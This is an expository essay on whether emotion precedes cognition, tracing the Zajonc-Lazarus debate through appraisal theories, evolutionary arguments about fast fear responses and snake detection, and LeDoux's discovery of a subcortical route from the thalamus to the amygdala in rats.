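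That last point is fair. It means that Zajonc had not demonstrated an emotion without appraisal, but it doesn't support the claim that every emotion involves appraisal. Lazarus still defended that claim, and in 1991 he called his position the strongest one possible. He held that appraisal is both sufficient for emotion, meaning that thoughts can produce it, and necessary, meaning that no emotion occurs without some kind of thought.

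His treatment of drugs supports the objection. Lazarus suggested that cocaine may produce euphoria indirectly, by making people feel energetic and powerful, so that they appraise their situation as excellent. He then argued that drug effects count against his view only if someone shows that they occur without any such appraisal. This puts the burden of proof on his opponents, and it is hard to meet because he also believed that people appraise their situation continually unless they are unconscious. He defended his position partly because it was simpler, since the alternative requires two ways of producing emotion, but there may well be two.

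Lazarus also had to explain how an appraisal can both cause an emotion and be part of it. He compared it to an infection. A microbe causes the disease and is present throughout it, and when the body destroys the microbe, the person is no longer ill. This isn't circular, because a doctor can find the microbe under a microscope without relying on the fever. To test appraisal in the same way, researchers would have to measure what a person takes an event to mean separately from the emotion, and show that the emotion never occurs without that appraisal.

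Some of the research on infants that Lazarus cited comes closer to this. Bertenthal and colleagues found that babies show fear at the edge of an apparent drop only once they have begun to crawl. Stenberg and Campos held babies' arms still and found undifferentiated distress at three months. At four months the babies looked angry and watched the hand restraining them, and at seven months they looked at the experimenter's face. Lazarus argued that a baby has to recognise an outside cause before it can be angry. This is plausible, and it predicts that no baby will show anger before it can tell that somebody else is in the way. But it concerns anger, which is more complicated than distress, and the three-month-olds were already distressed.

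### Which disagreements were about words

Several commentators concluded that the two men were mostly arguing about definitions. Leventhal and Scherer (1987), in *The Relationship of Emotion to Cognition*, thought so, and added that arguments of this kind seldom clarify anything of substance. The same observations fit both views if each side uses its own terms:

| Observation | In Zajonc's terms | In Lazarus's terms | What remains to find out |
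|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer an octagon they can't recognise | Affect without recognition | A preference, not an emotion | Whether the preference depends on unconscious recognition |
| People sweat at a syllable they can't name | Affect before recognition | Unconscious appraisal | How much of the syllable the brain identified |
| A drug makes a person elated | Emotion without appraisal | Emotion through a changed appraisal of one's own powers | Whether mood can change while the appraisal stays the same |

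In 1987 the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux tried to settle the matter by asking what the brain does with the stimulus. *Neuroscience Projections to Current Debates in Emotion Psychology* (Scherer, 1993) reports that he thought Lazarus was probably right that the brain always transforms the stimulus in some way before an emotion, and that Zajonc was right that this need not be high-level processing. LeDoux argued that the significance of a stimulus isn't one of its physical properties, so the brain has to compute it, and that one could choose to call this computation cognitive.

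Lazarus still objected when LeDoux wrote that the brain can compute affective significance without cognitive computations. Lazarus thought that computing significance was already a cognitive operation, however primitive. LeDoux had said that one could call it cognitive, so they disagreed here only about the word.

The cognitive primacy hypothesis is true but uninteresting if "cognition" is used in the wide sense. In the narrow sense, its truth depends on whether even the quickest fear requires unconscious categorisation, or whether a crude feature such as a looming shape is enough to trigger it. This is a factual question that defining emotion cannot settle, and neither Zajonc nor Lazarus had the data to answer it.

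Lazarus left one way to test his claim. In 1991 he considered birds that recognise danger through an inborn mechanism, and said it seemed most sensible to limit appraisal to evaluations that an animal has learned. Under that definition, inborn fear would occur without appraisal, so he would have to accept it as a counterexample, deny that the birds were afraid, or widen the definition.

### What Arnold had already said

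Magda Arnold had anticipated much of this in 1960. In *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, Kappas (2006) points out that she thought people could like or dislike a sensation before identifying its cause. Zajonc's 1980 paper did not cite her. Kappas argues that the debate was flawed from the start, because Zajonc attacked a version of appraisal theory that Arnold, its founder, did not hold.

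In one of Arnold's examples, someone jabs a finger towards your eye, and you pull back at once even if you know they don't intend to touch you. Arnold concluded that you must have estimated the harm in some immediate way, because you reacted despite knowing this. She thought that slower, reflective appraisal could then correct the first estimate and so change the emotion.

Kappas partly blames Lazarus for the confusion. Lazarus popularised the phrase "cognitive appraisal" and later said he had wanted to emphasise the complex and conscious judgements that appraisal must often involve. By 2001, near the end of his life, he was more impressed that appraisal could be instantaneous, even in complicated cases.

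Kappas shows convincingly that Zajonc and Arnold agreed about simple liking, but recognises that Arnold kept the word "emotion" for tendencies to act that need somewhat more processing. Arnold's account of first impressions also has the weakness that Zajonc found in Lazarus's. Her only evidence that an appraisal had happened was that the person pulls back. For a very simple dislike, it is hard to see how appraising the sensation as bad differs from disliking it.

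### Three levels of processing

To resolve the dispute, Leventhal and Scherer asked what kind of processing leads to an emotion, and they proposed three levels. At the sensory-motor level, inborn mechanisms respond to simple features, as when a baby screws up its face at a bitter taste. At the schematic level, a present event matches a pattern from memory that already carries an evaluation, so a person once bitten by a dog may tense at the sound of barking. At the conceptual level, people reason about what an event means. Someone might stroke a dog, read hours later that it has rabies, and become frightened.

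The levels can work at the same time and disagree. Lazarus adopted a similar distinction between automatic and deliberate appraisal, and used it to reinterpret a 1970 experiment by Carlyle Folkins. Participants read a sign saying that they would get an electric shock after a set time, which ranged from 30 seconds to several minutes. Those with the shortest wait showed the most stress, while those with three or five minutes began to tell themselves that a university researcher would not dare to injure them. Lazarus inferred that dread came first and that reassurance needed time. The dread still required cognition, since everyone had to read the sign.

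This theory can accommodate most of what Zajonc had claimed, because a reaction at the sensory-motor level is fast, unconscious and independent of recognition, at least in the narrow sense. But it extends "appraisal" to processes that Arnold's critics, and perhaps Lazarus himself, would have called reflexes, so an emotion without appraisal becomes even harder to find. The theory does let experimenters ask which level produces a given reaction, which is a better question than whether cognition is present at all.

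Lazarus tried to limit the concept of appraisal by separating it from knowledge. Knowledge, in his account, is what a person believes about how things work and what is happening. Appraisal adds what this means for the person. Two passengers may know equally well that their train is late, but only the one who will miss a funeral is upset. He thought that emotion requires some knowledge, but that knowledge alone does not produce it. This is close to Zajonc's point that liking involves the self in a way that knowing a cat is black does not. The two disagreed about whether this involvement of the self was itself a kind of cognition.

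### Scherer's ordered checks

Klaus Scherer, a Swiss-based psychologist, gave the most detailed account of what fast appraisal might consist of. In his model, which he began to present in 1979, people rapidly run through a fixed series of checks and keep repeating it as the situation changes. Scherer gave the example of a driver who has waited ten minutes for a parking space when someone else tries to slip into it. He used the example only for the later checks, but the full series would go something like this:

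1. Novelty. Something has changed: a car has appeared at the edge of the driver's view.
2. Intrinsic pleasantness. The sudden movement and the noise of the engine are slightly unpleasant in themselves, whatever they mean.
3. Goal significance. The other car is taking the space, which the driver did not expect, and the driver will now be late for an important appointment.
4. Coping potential. The driver works out who caused this, whether it was deliberate, and whether the other person (or the other car) is too strong to challenge.
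5. Compatibility with norms. Pushing in breaks a rule that the driver thinks people should follow.

Together these results would make the driver angry. If the intruder looked dangerous, the fourth check would give a different result and the driver might feel fear. If the other vehicle were an ambulance, the fifth check would find no violation, and the driver might only be frustrated.

Scherer also predicted that each result immediately affects the body. Novelty should raise the eyebrows, for instance, and an unexpected obstacle should draw them together. An angry face would therefore build up in stages. This prediction is more specific than anything Arnold or Lazarus proposed, and testing it could show that the theory is wrong.

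The check for pleasantness comes second in the series, before the driver has judged what the event means for the appointment. A positive or negative reaction can therefore arise before most of the appraisal, as Zajonc thought, but anger requires the later checks, as Lazarus thought. *Anxiety from a Phylogenetic Perspective* quotes Scherer's suggestion that simple forms of the first three checks are "hard-wired". If so, animals without a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, could perform them.

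Scherer defended the fixed order mainly on logical grounds. A driver, for example, can't decide how to cope with a threat before noticing it. This argument works well for putting the third check, on goals, before the fourth, on coping, but there is no logical reason why pleasantness has to come before goals. A thirsty walker might see that a pool of water is useful before finding it pretty, or at the same moment.

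Other appraisal theorists did not accept the fixed order. Lazarus called such stages problematic, and Scherer reported meeting opposition every time he gave a talk on the model. Most critics thought it more realistic that the brain evaluates several things at once. Scherer replied that small-scale parallel processing is compatible with a larger-scale sequence, and he built a small artificial neural network to illustrate this. The network's results often matched his predictions better when he switched on the checks one after another than when he switched them on together. However, he had written the predicted links between checks and emotions into the network, so the results show only that the theory is consistent.

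### Looking for the checks in the brain

If the checks happen in order, their effects should appear in that order in an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp with millisecond precision. Asking people about the order would help little, because Scherer thought that most appraisal is too fast and too far below awareness for them to report. Didier Grandjean and Scherer manipulated several checks in EEG experiments published in 2008. *Levels of Valence* cites this work as evidence that people process pleasantness before they process whether an event helps their goals.

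Later experiments from the same group used two tasks. In one, people saw pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, some familiar and some new. In the other, they gambled, and feedback showed whether they had won or lost and how much control and power they had over the outcome. Coutinho, Gentsch and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography*, reanalysed the recordings with machine learning. They trained a program on some participants and tested whether it could identify the experimental condition from other participants' signals.

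After the researchers averaged 20 trials to reduce noise, the program identified novelty from EEG with an average accuracy of 83.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy for power was 70.6 per cent. It could not consistently detect pleasantness, helpfulness to goals or control, and it found no sign of any of the five in the electrical activity of the facial muscles. The facial result is disappointing for a theory in which every check leaves a trace on the face, although the traces may have been too faint for this method. The success with novelty is not very surprising, because the new pictures were rare and the brain responds strongly to many kinds of rare event.

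Researchers can also detect a check without learning when it happened. Studies that do compare times face the problem Zajonc found in Nakashima's experiment, because it is hard to match a difference in novelty with an equally strong difference in a gambling prize. *Spatiotemporal pattern of appraising social and emotional relevance*, another study of brain potentials, describes the order in which people process different aspects of a stimulus as an open question.

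### Automatic appraisal and recent work

The Belgian psychologist Agnes Moors examined what "automatic" means. A process can be unintentional, unconscious or fast, or need little attention, and it may have some of these properties without the others. In a 2010 article, *Automatic Constructive Appraisal as a Candidate Cause of Emotion*, she also distinguished between retrieving an old evaluation and working out a new one. A person could plausibly retrieve "bad" automatically at the sight of a snake, but it is less obvious that anyone can automatically work out whether an unfamiliar event helps a goal they adopted a minute ago.

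Moors and colleagues tested Lazarus's view that appraisal can be quick and unintentional. They used stimuli that meant success or failure only in relation to the goal of a particular task. The stimuli had no lasting value of their own, so people had no stored evaluation to retrieve. Stimuli that meant success still sped up responses to positive words, and those that meant failure sped up responses to negative words. This supports Lazarus's view, but it does not show that appraisal is necessary for emotion, and the participants could see and recognise the stimuli.

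More recent publications mostly build on this idea of appraisal. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, a review published since mid-2025, treats appraisal as one of five components of an emotion and the one that starts it. Lazarus would have agreed, but the review assumes this claim without testing it.

*A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*, also published since mid-2025, addresses a point that mattered to both sides in the 1980s by proposing that babies make simple two-way appraisals early in life. It follows Scherer and Moors in placing appraisal before conscious feeling and in treating categorising and labelling as optional later steps. Although this is an appraisal theory, part of it would have suited Zajonc, because it allows emotion to occur without categorisation. However, the evidence would have to come from research on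 how appraisal develops, and the paper notes that there has been relatively little.

A third publication from the same period, *The relational ground of emotion*, criticises appraisal theories from the standpoint of Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people exist through their relations with others. It argues that the theories assume a self-contained individual who asks what an event means "for me", whereas some people appraise events in terms of obligations to ancestors or a wider cosmic balance. Scherer's check for norms could cover some of these appraisals. The criticism concerns what people appraise and on whose behalf, and does not address whether appraisal comes before or after a first affective reaction.

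### Is affect a kind of cognition?

Some psychologists came to doubt that affect and cognition were distinct. Duncan and Barrett (2007), in *Affect is a form of cognition*, start from Ulric Neisser's 1967 definition of cognition, which covers all the ways people transform, store and use sensory input. They argue that affect meets this definition because it turns information about the world into a bodily state that represents what the world means for the person. They accept that people experience feeling and thinking as different, but deny that this reflects a division in the brain.

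Duncan and Barrett support this with anatomy. The amygdala, which many researchers regarded as an emotional structure, sends connections back to every stage of the visual pathway, including the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Regions at the front of the brain that researchers had called cognitive help to produce affective states as well as regulate them. Duncan and Barrett also cite an experiment in which black and white gratings that had previously appeared with emotionally powerful pictures produced a stronger response over the primary visual cortex about 50 milliseconds after they came on. They think this is too soon for a signal to have reached the affective circuits and come back, and suggest that the visual cortex had itself learned the association.

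This is a good argument against two self-contained systems, and so against Zajonc's stronger claims of independence. It bears less on whether emotion or cognition comes first. Neisser defines cognition in the wide sense, and two functions can share brain tissue and still differ in timing. If the visual cortex responds to learned value within 50 milliseconds, information about good and bad may be available before the brain has identified the object. But the gratings were very simple stimuli, and the response may have reflected only learned attention to them.

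This argument rests on Barrett's constructionist theory, which holds that people always have some "core affect", a bodily state that feels more or less pleasant and more or less activated. It becomes fear or anger when the brain interprets it using a concept learned from earlier experience. Schachter also explained emotion as arousal plus interpretation, but he thought the arousal felt much the same in every emotion, whereas core affect is already pleasant or unpleasant. In Barrett's theory, then, emotion requires categorisation but affect does not. The walker could feel unpleasant arousal before recognising anything, but it would become fear only when the brain interpreted it as fear.

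### Fear that persists against belief

Philosophers have had a similar dispute. Robert Solomon argued in *The Passions* (1976) that emotions are judgements, so being angry with someone is judging that they have wronged you. Martha Nussbaum developed a related view in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), in which an emotion is a judgement that something outside our control matters greatly to our flourishing. Grief, for instance, includes the thought that someone central to one's life is gone. These theories explain why emotions are about things, and why learning that an insult was a misunderstanding can end one's anger.

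Philosophers who hold that emotions are judgements have trouble explaining somebody who sincerely believes that house spiders are harmless and is terrified of them. If fear is a judgement of danger, this person judges spiders to be both dangerous and harmless. Nussbaum accepted that people can hold conflicting judgements, especially when one dates from childhood. Lazarus similarly proposed in 1991 that someone can make two contradictory appraisals at once, one conscious and the other not. But a person with a phobia doesn't seem confused in the same way as someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is shut. Solomon later allowed that some judgements are bodily and never put into words, which made his view harder to distinguish from those of his opponents.

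Jesse Prinz, in *Gut Reactions* (2004), combined James's theory with Lazarus's. He argued that an emotion is a perception of changes in one's body, and that it represents danger or loss because these reliably cause such changes. On this view, the fear of spiders resembles a visual illusion. The body can go on registering danger after we have learned that there is none, just as two lines can go on looking unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. The difficulty with this comparison is that people with phobias often think their fear is unreasonable, while nobody thinks it unreasonable to see an illusion.

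Jenefer Robinson and Paul Griffiths emphasised speed more. In *Deeper than Reason* (2005), Robinson argued that an emotion begins with a quick, non-conceptual appraisal, roughly "bad" or "threat", which triggers the bodily response. Cognitive monitoring follows and may calm the reaction. She had earlier used startle as a model for emotion, although Lazarus had classed it as a mere reflex and not an emotion. In *What Emotions Really Are* (1997), Griffiths argued that fear, anger, disgust and a few others are automatic programmes, largely unaffected by a person's beliefs. He thought that guilt and envy work differently, and that the word "emotion" covers more than one kind of thing.

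Arnold's example of the jabbing finger fits Robinson's and Griffiths's accounts, because the flinch is over before reflection could stop it. Fear of a spider is harder for them to explain, since it can last as long as the spider is in the room, which leaves plenty of time for thought to correct it. Griffiths would say that the programme is closed to such correction. But therapy can reduce phobias, so some kinds of experience must be able to change the programme, even if argument has little effect on it.

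Fear of something a person believes is harmless is good evidence that affect can be independent of considered opinion. It doesn't show that affect can occur without recognition, because the frightened person usually knows that the thing on the wall is a spider, and would not have been afraid of some other small, dark object.

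## The evolutionary argument for fast emotional responses

Fear that doesn't depend on knowledge could help an animal that has no time to find out what it is facing. Zajonc argued this in 1980 using the example of a rabbit that meets a snake. The rabbit can't stop to study the length of the snake's fangs or the pattern of its markings. To escape, it must run before it is fully sure that the movement nearby is a snake, on the basis of what Zajonc called "minimal cognitive engagement".

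The passage is only a few sentences long and cites no research on rabbits. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Predators can strike within moments, and the first signs of one are usually ambiguous.
2. Ignoring a real predator costs an animal far more than running from a harmless noise.
3. Identifying the source of a noise takes time, and the predator may strike in the meantime.
4. Natural selection therefore favoured animals that react to weak early signs, before they have identified the source.
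5. In mammals, fear produces this reaction.
6. So fear can arise before recognition.

### The smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse worked out the mathematics of false alarms. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, asks when an animal should react to an uncertain sign of danger. Let *p* be the probability of a threat given the sign, *C* the cost of responding, and *H* the harm that responding would prevent. An animal that responds pays *C* whether or not the threat is real. An animal that does nothing loses *H* if the threat is real and nothing otherwise, which averages out at *p* × *H*. It should therefore respond whenever

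*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

If a dash for the burrow uses 200 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 200,000, a rabbit gains on average by running whenever the chance of an attack is greater than 1 in 1,000. At exactly that risk, 1,000 runs would include an average of 999 from harmless things and one from a predator. The rabbit would break even, because the runs would use 200,000 calories in total, equivalent to the harm from the one attack they prevented. Nesse used an impala and slightly larger numbers with the same ratio. He called the result the smoke detector principle, because people put up with an alarm that goes off over burnt toast so that it will also go off in a fire.

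The figure of 999 false alarms applies only to signs right at the threshold. Many signs are more suspicious than that, so the overall share is lower. To estimate it, Nesse assumed that harmless and dangerous sources produce noises of varying loudness, in two overlapping bell curves. The further apart the curves are, the better the animal can tell danger from noise. In each of these cases an attack costs 1,000 times as much as a response:

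| Distance between the curves | Signs that come from real danger | Harmless signs the animal flees from | False alarms among all flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 50% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 2 standard deviations | 10% | 91.3% | 89% |
| 4 standard deviations | 10% | about 21% | 65% |

The animal in the middle row ignores only 4 real dangers in 10,000, but nearly nine in ten of its flights are unnecessary. The cases are hypothetical because Nesse could find no data on how much the curves overlap in real animals.

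Nesse wrote that better discrimination helps only a little, and that the animal in the last row flees from harmless signs as often as before. The second statement seems to be a mistake, because the 65 per cent, which is correct, follows only if the animal flees from about 21 per cent of harmless signs instead of 91. Telling lions from mice more accurately would therefore let it flee needlessly far less often. If accuracy took no extra time, natural selection should favour it along with a low threshold.

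### The cost of delay

The case for a fast response depends on the danger of waiting, which is separate from Nesse's formula. An animal could follow the formula and still take a long look at a bush, decide that the risk was 1 in 500, and then run.

Suppose that rabbits hear 1,000 rustles, 10 of them made by snakes, and that each run and each attack uses up as many calories as before. If the rabbits run from every rustle immediately, they always escape and use 200,000 calories. If they wait half a second, they can tell which rustles are snakes and run only from those, which uses 2,000 calories. But suppose the delay lets the snakes catch them in two of the 10 encounters. They lose another 400,000 calories in those attacks, so acting on the crude early signal uses about half as many calories as waiting for the accurate one.

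If waiting leads to capture in only one snake encounter in 100, the expected loss is 20,000 calories and the rabbits do much better by waiting. The two strategies are about equal at one capture in 10. The argument therefore works for ambushes and is much weaker for dangers that develop slowly. It gives no reason to expect that liking for an octagon comes before recognition, because taking three seconds to choose between octagons puts no one in danger.

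An animal can also combine the two strategies by making a low-effort response first and checking afterwards. A rabbit can freeze, and a walker can jump back from a coiled shape and then look at it.

### Preparedness, the fear module and snake detection

If selection shaped fear in this way, people might fear ancient dangers more readily than modern ones. In 1970 and 1971 the American psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that primates are biologically prepared to learn certain fears. They still have to learn these fears, but one bad experience may be enough. Seligman also thought that a prepared fear fades slowly when nothing bad follows the feared object, and that reasoning has little influence on it. This would explain why people develop phobias of snakes or heights far more often than of electric sockets.

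*Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001) cites three studies of 206 phobic patients in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland. Raters scored the object of each phobia from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it was probably dangerous to people under most circumstances before modern technology. Most phobias scored 4 or 5. But such ratings are easy to make after the fact, since almost anything that frightens people could have hurt somebody in the Stone Age.

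A rival explanation is closer to Lazarus's view. In *Understanding animal fears*, people's ratings of an animal's unpredictability accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in fear between animals, and their ratings of its uncontrollability accounted for 94 per cent. These ratings are appraisals, although people may also call an animal unpredictable because it frightens them.

Öhman and Mineka developed preparedness into the theory of a fear module, a partly independent system for dealing with threats to life. They gave it four properties:

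- Selectivity: it responds most readily to things that threatened our distant ancestors, though learning can add others.
- Automaticity: it responds whether or not the person wants it to, and even to things the person has not consciously seen.
- Encapsulation: once it starts, conscious thought has little power to stop it.
- Specialised circuitry: it depends on a network of old brain structures centred on the amygdala.

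Öhman and Mineka compared the four properties to the signs a doctor uses to make a diagnosis, which are more convincing together. They didn't treat any one property as proof of an evolved module. Long practice, for example, can also make a skill automatic.

The anthropologist Lynne Isbell proposed in 2006 that snakes had shaped primate eyesight. The evolutionary pressure came from the need to spot camouflaged snakes, according to *The hidden snake in the grass*, by Soares, Lindström and colleagues. Dinh, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala*, explain that snakes had longer to exert this pressure than carnivores or birds of prey because they were the first of primates' modern predators. The visual part of Isbell's snake detection theory could be true even if primates spotted snakes unusually well but felt nothing about them.

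### How quickly people find snakes

Most behavioural tests of these ideas use visual search, in which people look for the odd picture out in a grid. Arne Öhman, Anders Flykt and Francisco Esteves reported in *Emotion drives attention* (2001) that people found a snake or spider among flowers or mushrooms faster than a flower or mushroom among snakes or spiders. Adding pictures to the grid slowed the search for flowers and mushrooms but not for snakes and spiders. This suggests that people checked the whole grid at once when looking for the animals but checked the pictures one by one when looking for flowers or mushrooms. People who feared snakes but not spiders, or the reverse, were especially quick to find the animal they feared.

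Children show a similar advantage. In *Detecting the Snake in the Grass* (2008), Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache report that preschool children and adults looking for one target among eight other pictures found snakes faster than flowers, frogs or caterpillars. In *Superior detection of threat-relevant stimuli in infancy* (2010), they report that babies of 8 to 14 months, few of whom would have had a bad experience with snakes, also responded faster to snakes than to flowers.

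Spiders can attract attention even when people aren't looking for them. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* cites an experiment in which 53 per cent of people noticed, located and identified an unexpected spider, compared with 10 per cent for a housefly. But it describes the evidence on spiders as mixed. In another experiment it cites, people found snakes faster than spiders when the search was harder.

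Many of these searches compare animals with plants, so the advantage may apply to animals in general. In *Fear, but not fear-relevance, modulates reaction times in visual search*, Soares, Esteves and Flykt tested snakes and spiders against cats and fish, and found no advantage for snakes and spiders in their first experiment. The preschoolers did find snakes faster than frogs, so a general advantage for animals can't fully explain the results, but the size of the effect depends on the comparison.

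In 2006 Isabelle Blanchette found that people picked out guns and syringes as quickly as snakes and spiders, and Elaine Fox and colleagues found the same for guns and snakes the following year. Guns and syringes are too recent for people to have evolved a special response to them, so learning must be able to produce equally fast detection. In Öhman and Mineka's theory, learning can add new triggers, but these should usually need more processing than ancient ones. If adults detect modern and ancient threats equally fast, their speed with snakes is not evidence of a special adaptation. The results with babies are better evidence, because babies have had less chance to learn.

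Finding a snake quickly is also different from being afraid of it. According to the University of Virginia, LoBue and DeLoache made this point themselves and said their study did not prove an innate fear of snakes.

### How quickly people learn to fear them

Studies of learning come closer to measuring fear. In 1975 Öhman and colleagues showed people pictures for eight seconds each and followed some of them with a shock that was uncomfortable but not painful. They then showed the pictures ten more times without the shock. One shock was enough to produce a lasting skin conductance response to a threatening picture, such as a snake, but five were not enough for a neutral picture, such as a house. Other participants got the shocks at unrelated times and showed no such difference, so general jumpiness couldn't explain the result.

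In the 1980s, researchers compared how easily people learn to fear snakes and guns, using loud noises in place of shocks. The Psychologist reports that people learned to fear the snakes much more easily, even though the noises matched the sound of a gun. This favours preparedness over the simpler idea that people learn faster about anything they already know to be dangerous.

Later researchers often failed to find that learned fear of snakes and spiders is especially persistent. A systematic review in 2018 found support for this effect in only 10 of 32 experiments, which had 1,887 participants in total. The reviewers concluded that preparedness does not explain the origin of phobias. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that counting successes and failures is misleading when the experiments are small. An experiment with 54 participants,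 the median sample size, would have detected the likely effect only about 27 to 54 per cent of the time.

Del Giudice examined the significant results and concluded that selective reporting could not explain all of them. He estimated that the difference between threatening and neutral pictures accounted for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in responses. Leaving out the experiments by Öhman's group reduced this to 1.2 per cent. The effect is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the early experiments suggested. Del Giudice defends preparedness but accepts that the effect may be too weak to explain phobias.

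Experiments with monkeys give preparedness better support. In 1984 Susan Mineka and colleagues found that laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys came to fear snakes just by watching wild-reared monkeys react to them. In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears* notes that the fear was as strong three months later. Michael Cook and Mineka later edited videotapes so that frightened monkeys seemed to be reacting to flowers, but the monkeys that watched the tapes did not learn to fear flowers.

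But these monkeys had to learn to fear snakes, whereas monkeys may not need to learn to spot them quickly. *The lurking snake in the grass* (2012) cites a study in which laboratory-reared monkeys that had never encountered a snake still prioritised snakes in visual search. If both findings hold for the same animals, a monkey can detect snakes quickly before it has learned to fear them. Rapid detection would then be part of vision, and affect would come later.

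Experience seems to weaken the fear of snakes in people as well. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* compared experts, firefighters and students, and found that people with more experience of snakes feared them less. People who had been bitten by a snake also feared them less, whereas one-trial learning would predict more fear. But people who dislike snakes rarely choose to work with them, so the difference may have existed before the bites.

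### Does it follow that affect comes first?

The evolutionary argument gives good reason to expect low thresholds and, where delay is dangerous, fast responses. But none of these behavioural experiments shows that fear comes before recognition. Öhman's participants looked at each picture for eight seconds, far longer than it takes to recognise a snake. In the visual search experiments, people had to work out which picture differed from the others, and nobody checked whether they felt anything before they did.

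An animal may also respond to a threat before it feels afraid. Öhman and Mineka suggest that early animals needed only to detect threats and escape them by reflex. They think fear evolved later, as a state between stimulus and response that lets an animal choose whether to freeze, flee or fight. If so, the fastest escape may still be a reflex, and fear may follow it. Lazarus, who did not count startle as an emotion, could accept that the rabbit jumps before it recognises the snake and still deny that the rabbit is afraid at that moment.

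Even if the first response is fear, something has to set it off. Nesse's formula uses the probability of a threat *given the sign*, so the animal must be able to tell some signs from others. Otherwise it would have to run from everything or from nothing. Nesse points out that the animal need not calculate probabilities, but it does need some system for assessing how likely the danger is. Öhman likewise argued that the module needs a first stage that extracts simple features, such as a snake's winding shape or a spider's hairy body and many legs, and makes a preliminary identification. Lazarus would have called this an appraisal. It could also be called categorising, since the rabbit has already classed the movement as a possible snake.

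A defender of Zajonc can reply that this counts too much as cognition. A smoke detector responds to smoke without any knowledge of fire. A mechanism that responds to winding shapes likewise need not represent a snake, and it would also respond to a garden hose. The winding shape could be one of the vague features that Zajonc called preferenda. Encapsulation supports this reply, because if a crude detector can only raise an alarm, and the rabbit can't use its output to remember or reason about snakes, there is little reason to call that output knowledge.

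This is a reasonable reply for a sudden movement or a looming shadow, but it is harder to defend as the detector gets more selective. LoBue and DeLoache's preschoolers found snakes faster than caterpillars, which also look long and legless at a glance, so the advantage for snakes probably depended on something more specific than a long, thin shape. A mechanism that distinguishes snakes from caterpillars, hoses and ropes would perform much of the processing needed to recognise a snake, even if the animal never became aware of it.

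## The fast route to the amygdala, from 1984

To detect danger before identifying its source, the brain needs a sensory route that bypasses the areas that do the identifying. Anatomy textbooks in the early 1980s showed no such route for hearing. In their account, signals went from the ear to the auditory cortex, which identifies sounds, and from there to the rest of the brain. Joseph LeDoux, who later tried to settle the argument between Zajonc and Lazarus, found a shortcut in rats that leads to the amygdala, a structure in the temporal lobe that helps detect and learn about threats.

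### The lesion experiments

LeDoux wanted to know how a rat learns to fear a sound. The rat hears a tone and then gets a brief, mild shock to its feet. After a few pairings, sometimes only one, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and raises its heart rate and blood pressure. The rat did not fear the tone before the pairings, so it must have learned the fear.

Sound signals pass from the ear to the midbrain, then to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the auditory cortex. LeDoux (1994), in *Emotion, Memory and the Brain*, describes how his laboratory worked out how far along this path a tone must travel to become frightening:

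1. The researchers damaged the auditory cortex. The rats still learned to fear the tone.
2. In other rats they damaged the auditory thalamus or the auditory midbrain. These rats could not learn the fear, so the signal had to reach the thalamus but did not have to go on to the cortex.
3. This was puzzling, because textbooks gave the thalamus no other target. The team injected tracers, which neurons absorb and carry along their fibres. According to *Identifying the Brain Structures Involved in Conditioned Fear*, an online teaching module, the tracers revealed fibres running from the auditory thalamus to four regions below the cortex.
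4. The researchers put these targets out of action one at a time. Only damage to the amygdala abolished the learned fear.

LeDoux, Akira Sakaguchi and Donald Reis published the first of these results in 1984. Later experiments traced the route through the amygdala. Signals enter at its lateral nucleus and leave through its central nucleus, which connects to the parts of the brainstem that control heart rate and breathing. Damage to the central nucleus stopped the rise in blood pressure and reduced the freezing, while damage to areas beyond it abolished only one of these responses. Fear in a rat is therefore a set of separate responses with a common trigger, even though it looks like a single state.

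The route through the cortex can also support fear learning. Romanski and LeDoux (1992) destroyed the whole auditory cortex on both sides of the brain, and the rats still froze and raised their blood pressure about as much as healthy rats. Grosso (2015) recounts that Romanski and LeDoux also compared the direct route from the thalamus to the amygdala with the longer one through the cortex, and found that rats could learn the fear if either route was intact, but not if both were damaged. LeDoux called the direct route the "low road" and the cortical route the "high road".

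Some later lesion studies by Michael Davis and colleagues questioned whether the low road could support this learning. LeDoux (2000), in *Emotion Circuits in the Brain*, replied that in single-neuron recordings, learning over trials was slower in the cortical route than in the low road. This is good evidence that learning starts in the low road, but not that the low road is sufficient for it.

### How much time the low road saves

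LeDoux told Big Think that a sound takes about 10 or 12 milliseconds to reach a rat's amygdala by the low road. In *The Emotional Brain* (1996), he wrote that the high road takes almost twice as long. The low road is faster because it has fewer links between neurons, and each link adds time.

So the low road is faster by roughly ten milliseconds. Freezing that much later would hardly harm a rat, and the responses LeDoux measured developed over several seconds. The gap may be larger when the cortex has to analyse something more complicated than a tone.

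LeDoux illustrated the two roads with a hiker who sees a slender, curved shape on the path. The thalamus sends a rough version of the image to the amygdala, which sets off a fear response. Meanwhile, the visual cortex works out whether the shape is a snake and, if it isn't, calms the response. The picture became one of the best-known illustrations of affect coming first. According to its caption, LeDoux generalised it from what he knew of the auditory system, so at that point it was mostly an extrapolation from rats hearing tones to people seeing snakes.

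In 1980 Zajonc proposed a partly independent system for affect but could not say where in the brain it was. LeDoux then found a pathway that bypassed the cortex, and wrote that it might let emotional responses begin "before we completely recognize what it is we are reacting to". Sheila Murphy and Zajonc cited his work in 1993 to support affective primacy.

The lesions are stronger evidence for the causal claim than for the temporal one. A rat without an auditory cortex can still learn to fear a tone, so the fear can't depend on the cortex having identified the tone. Measurements of speed couldn't show this as directly.

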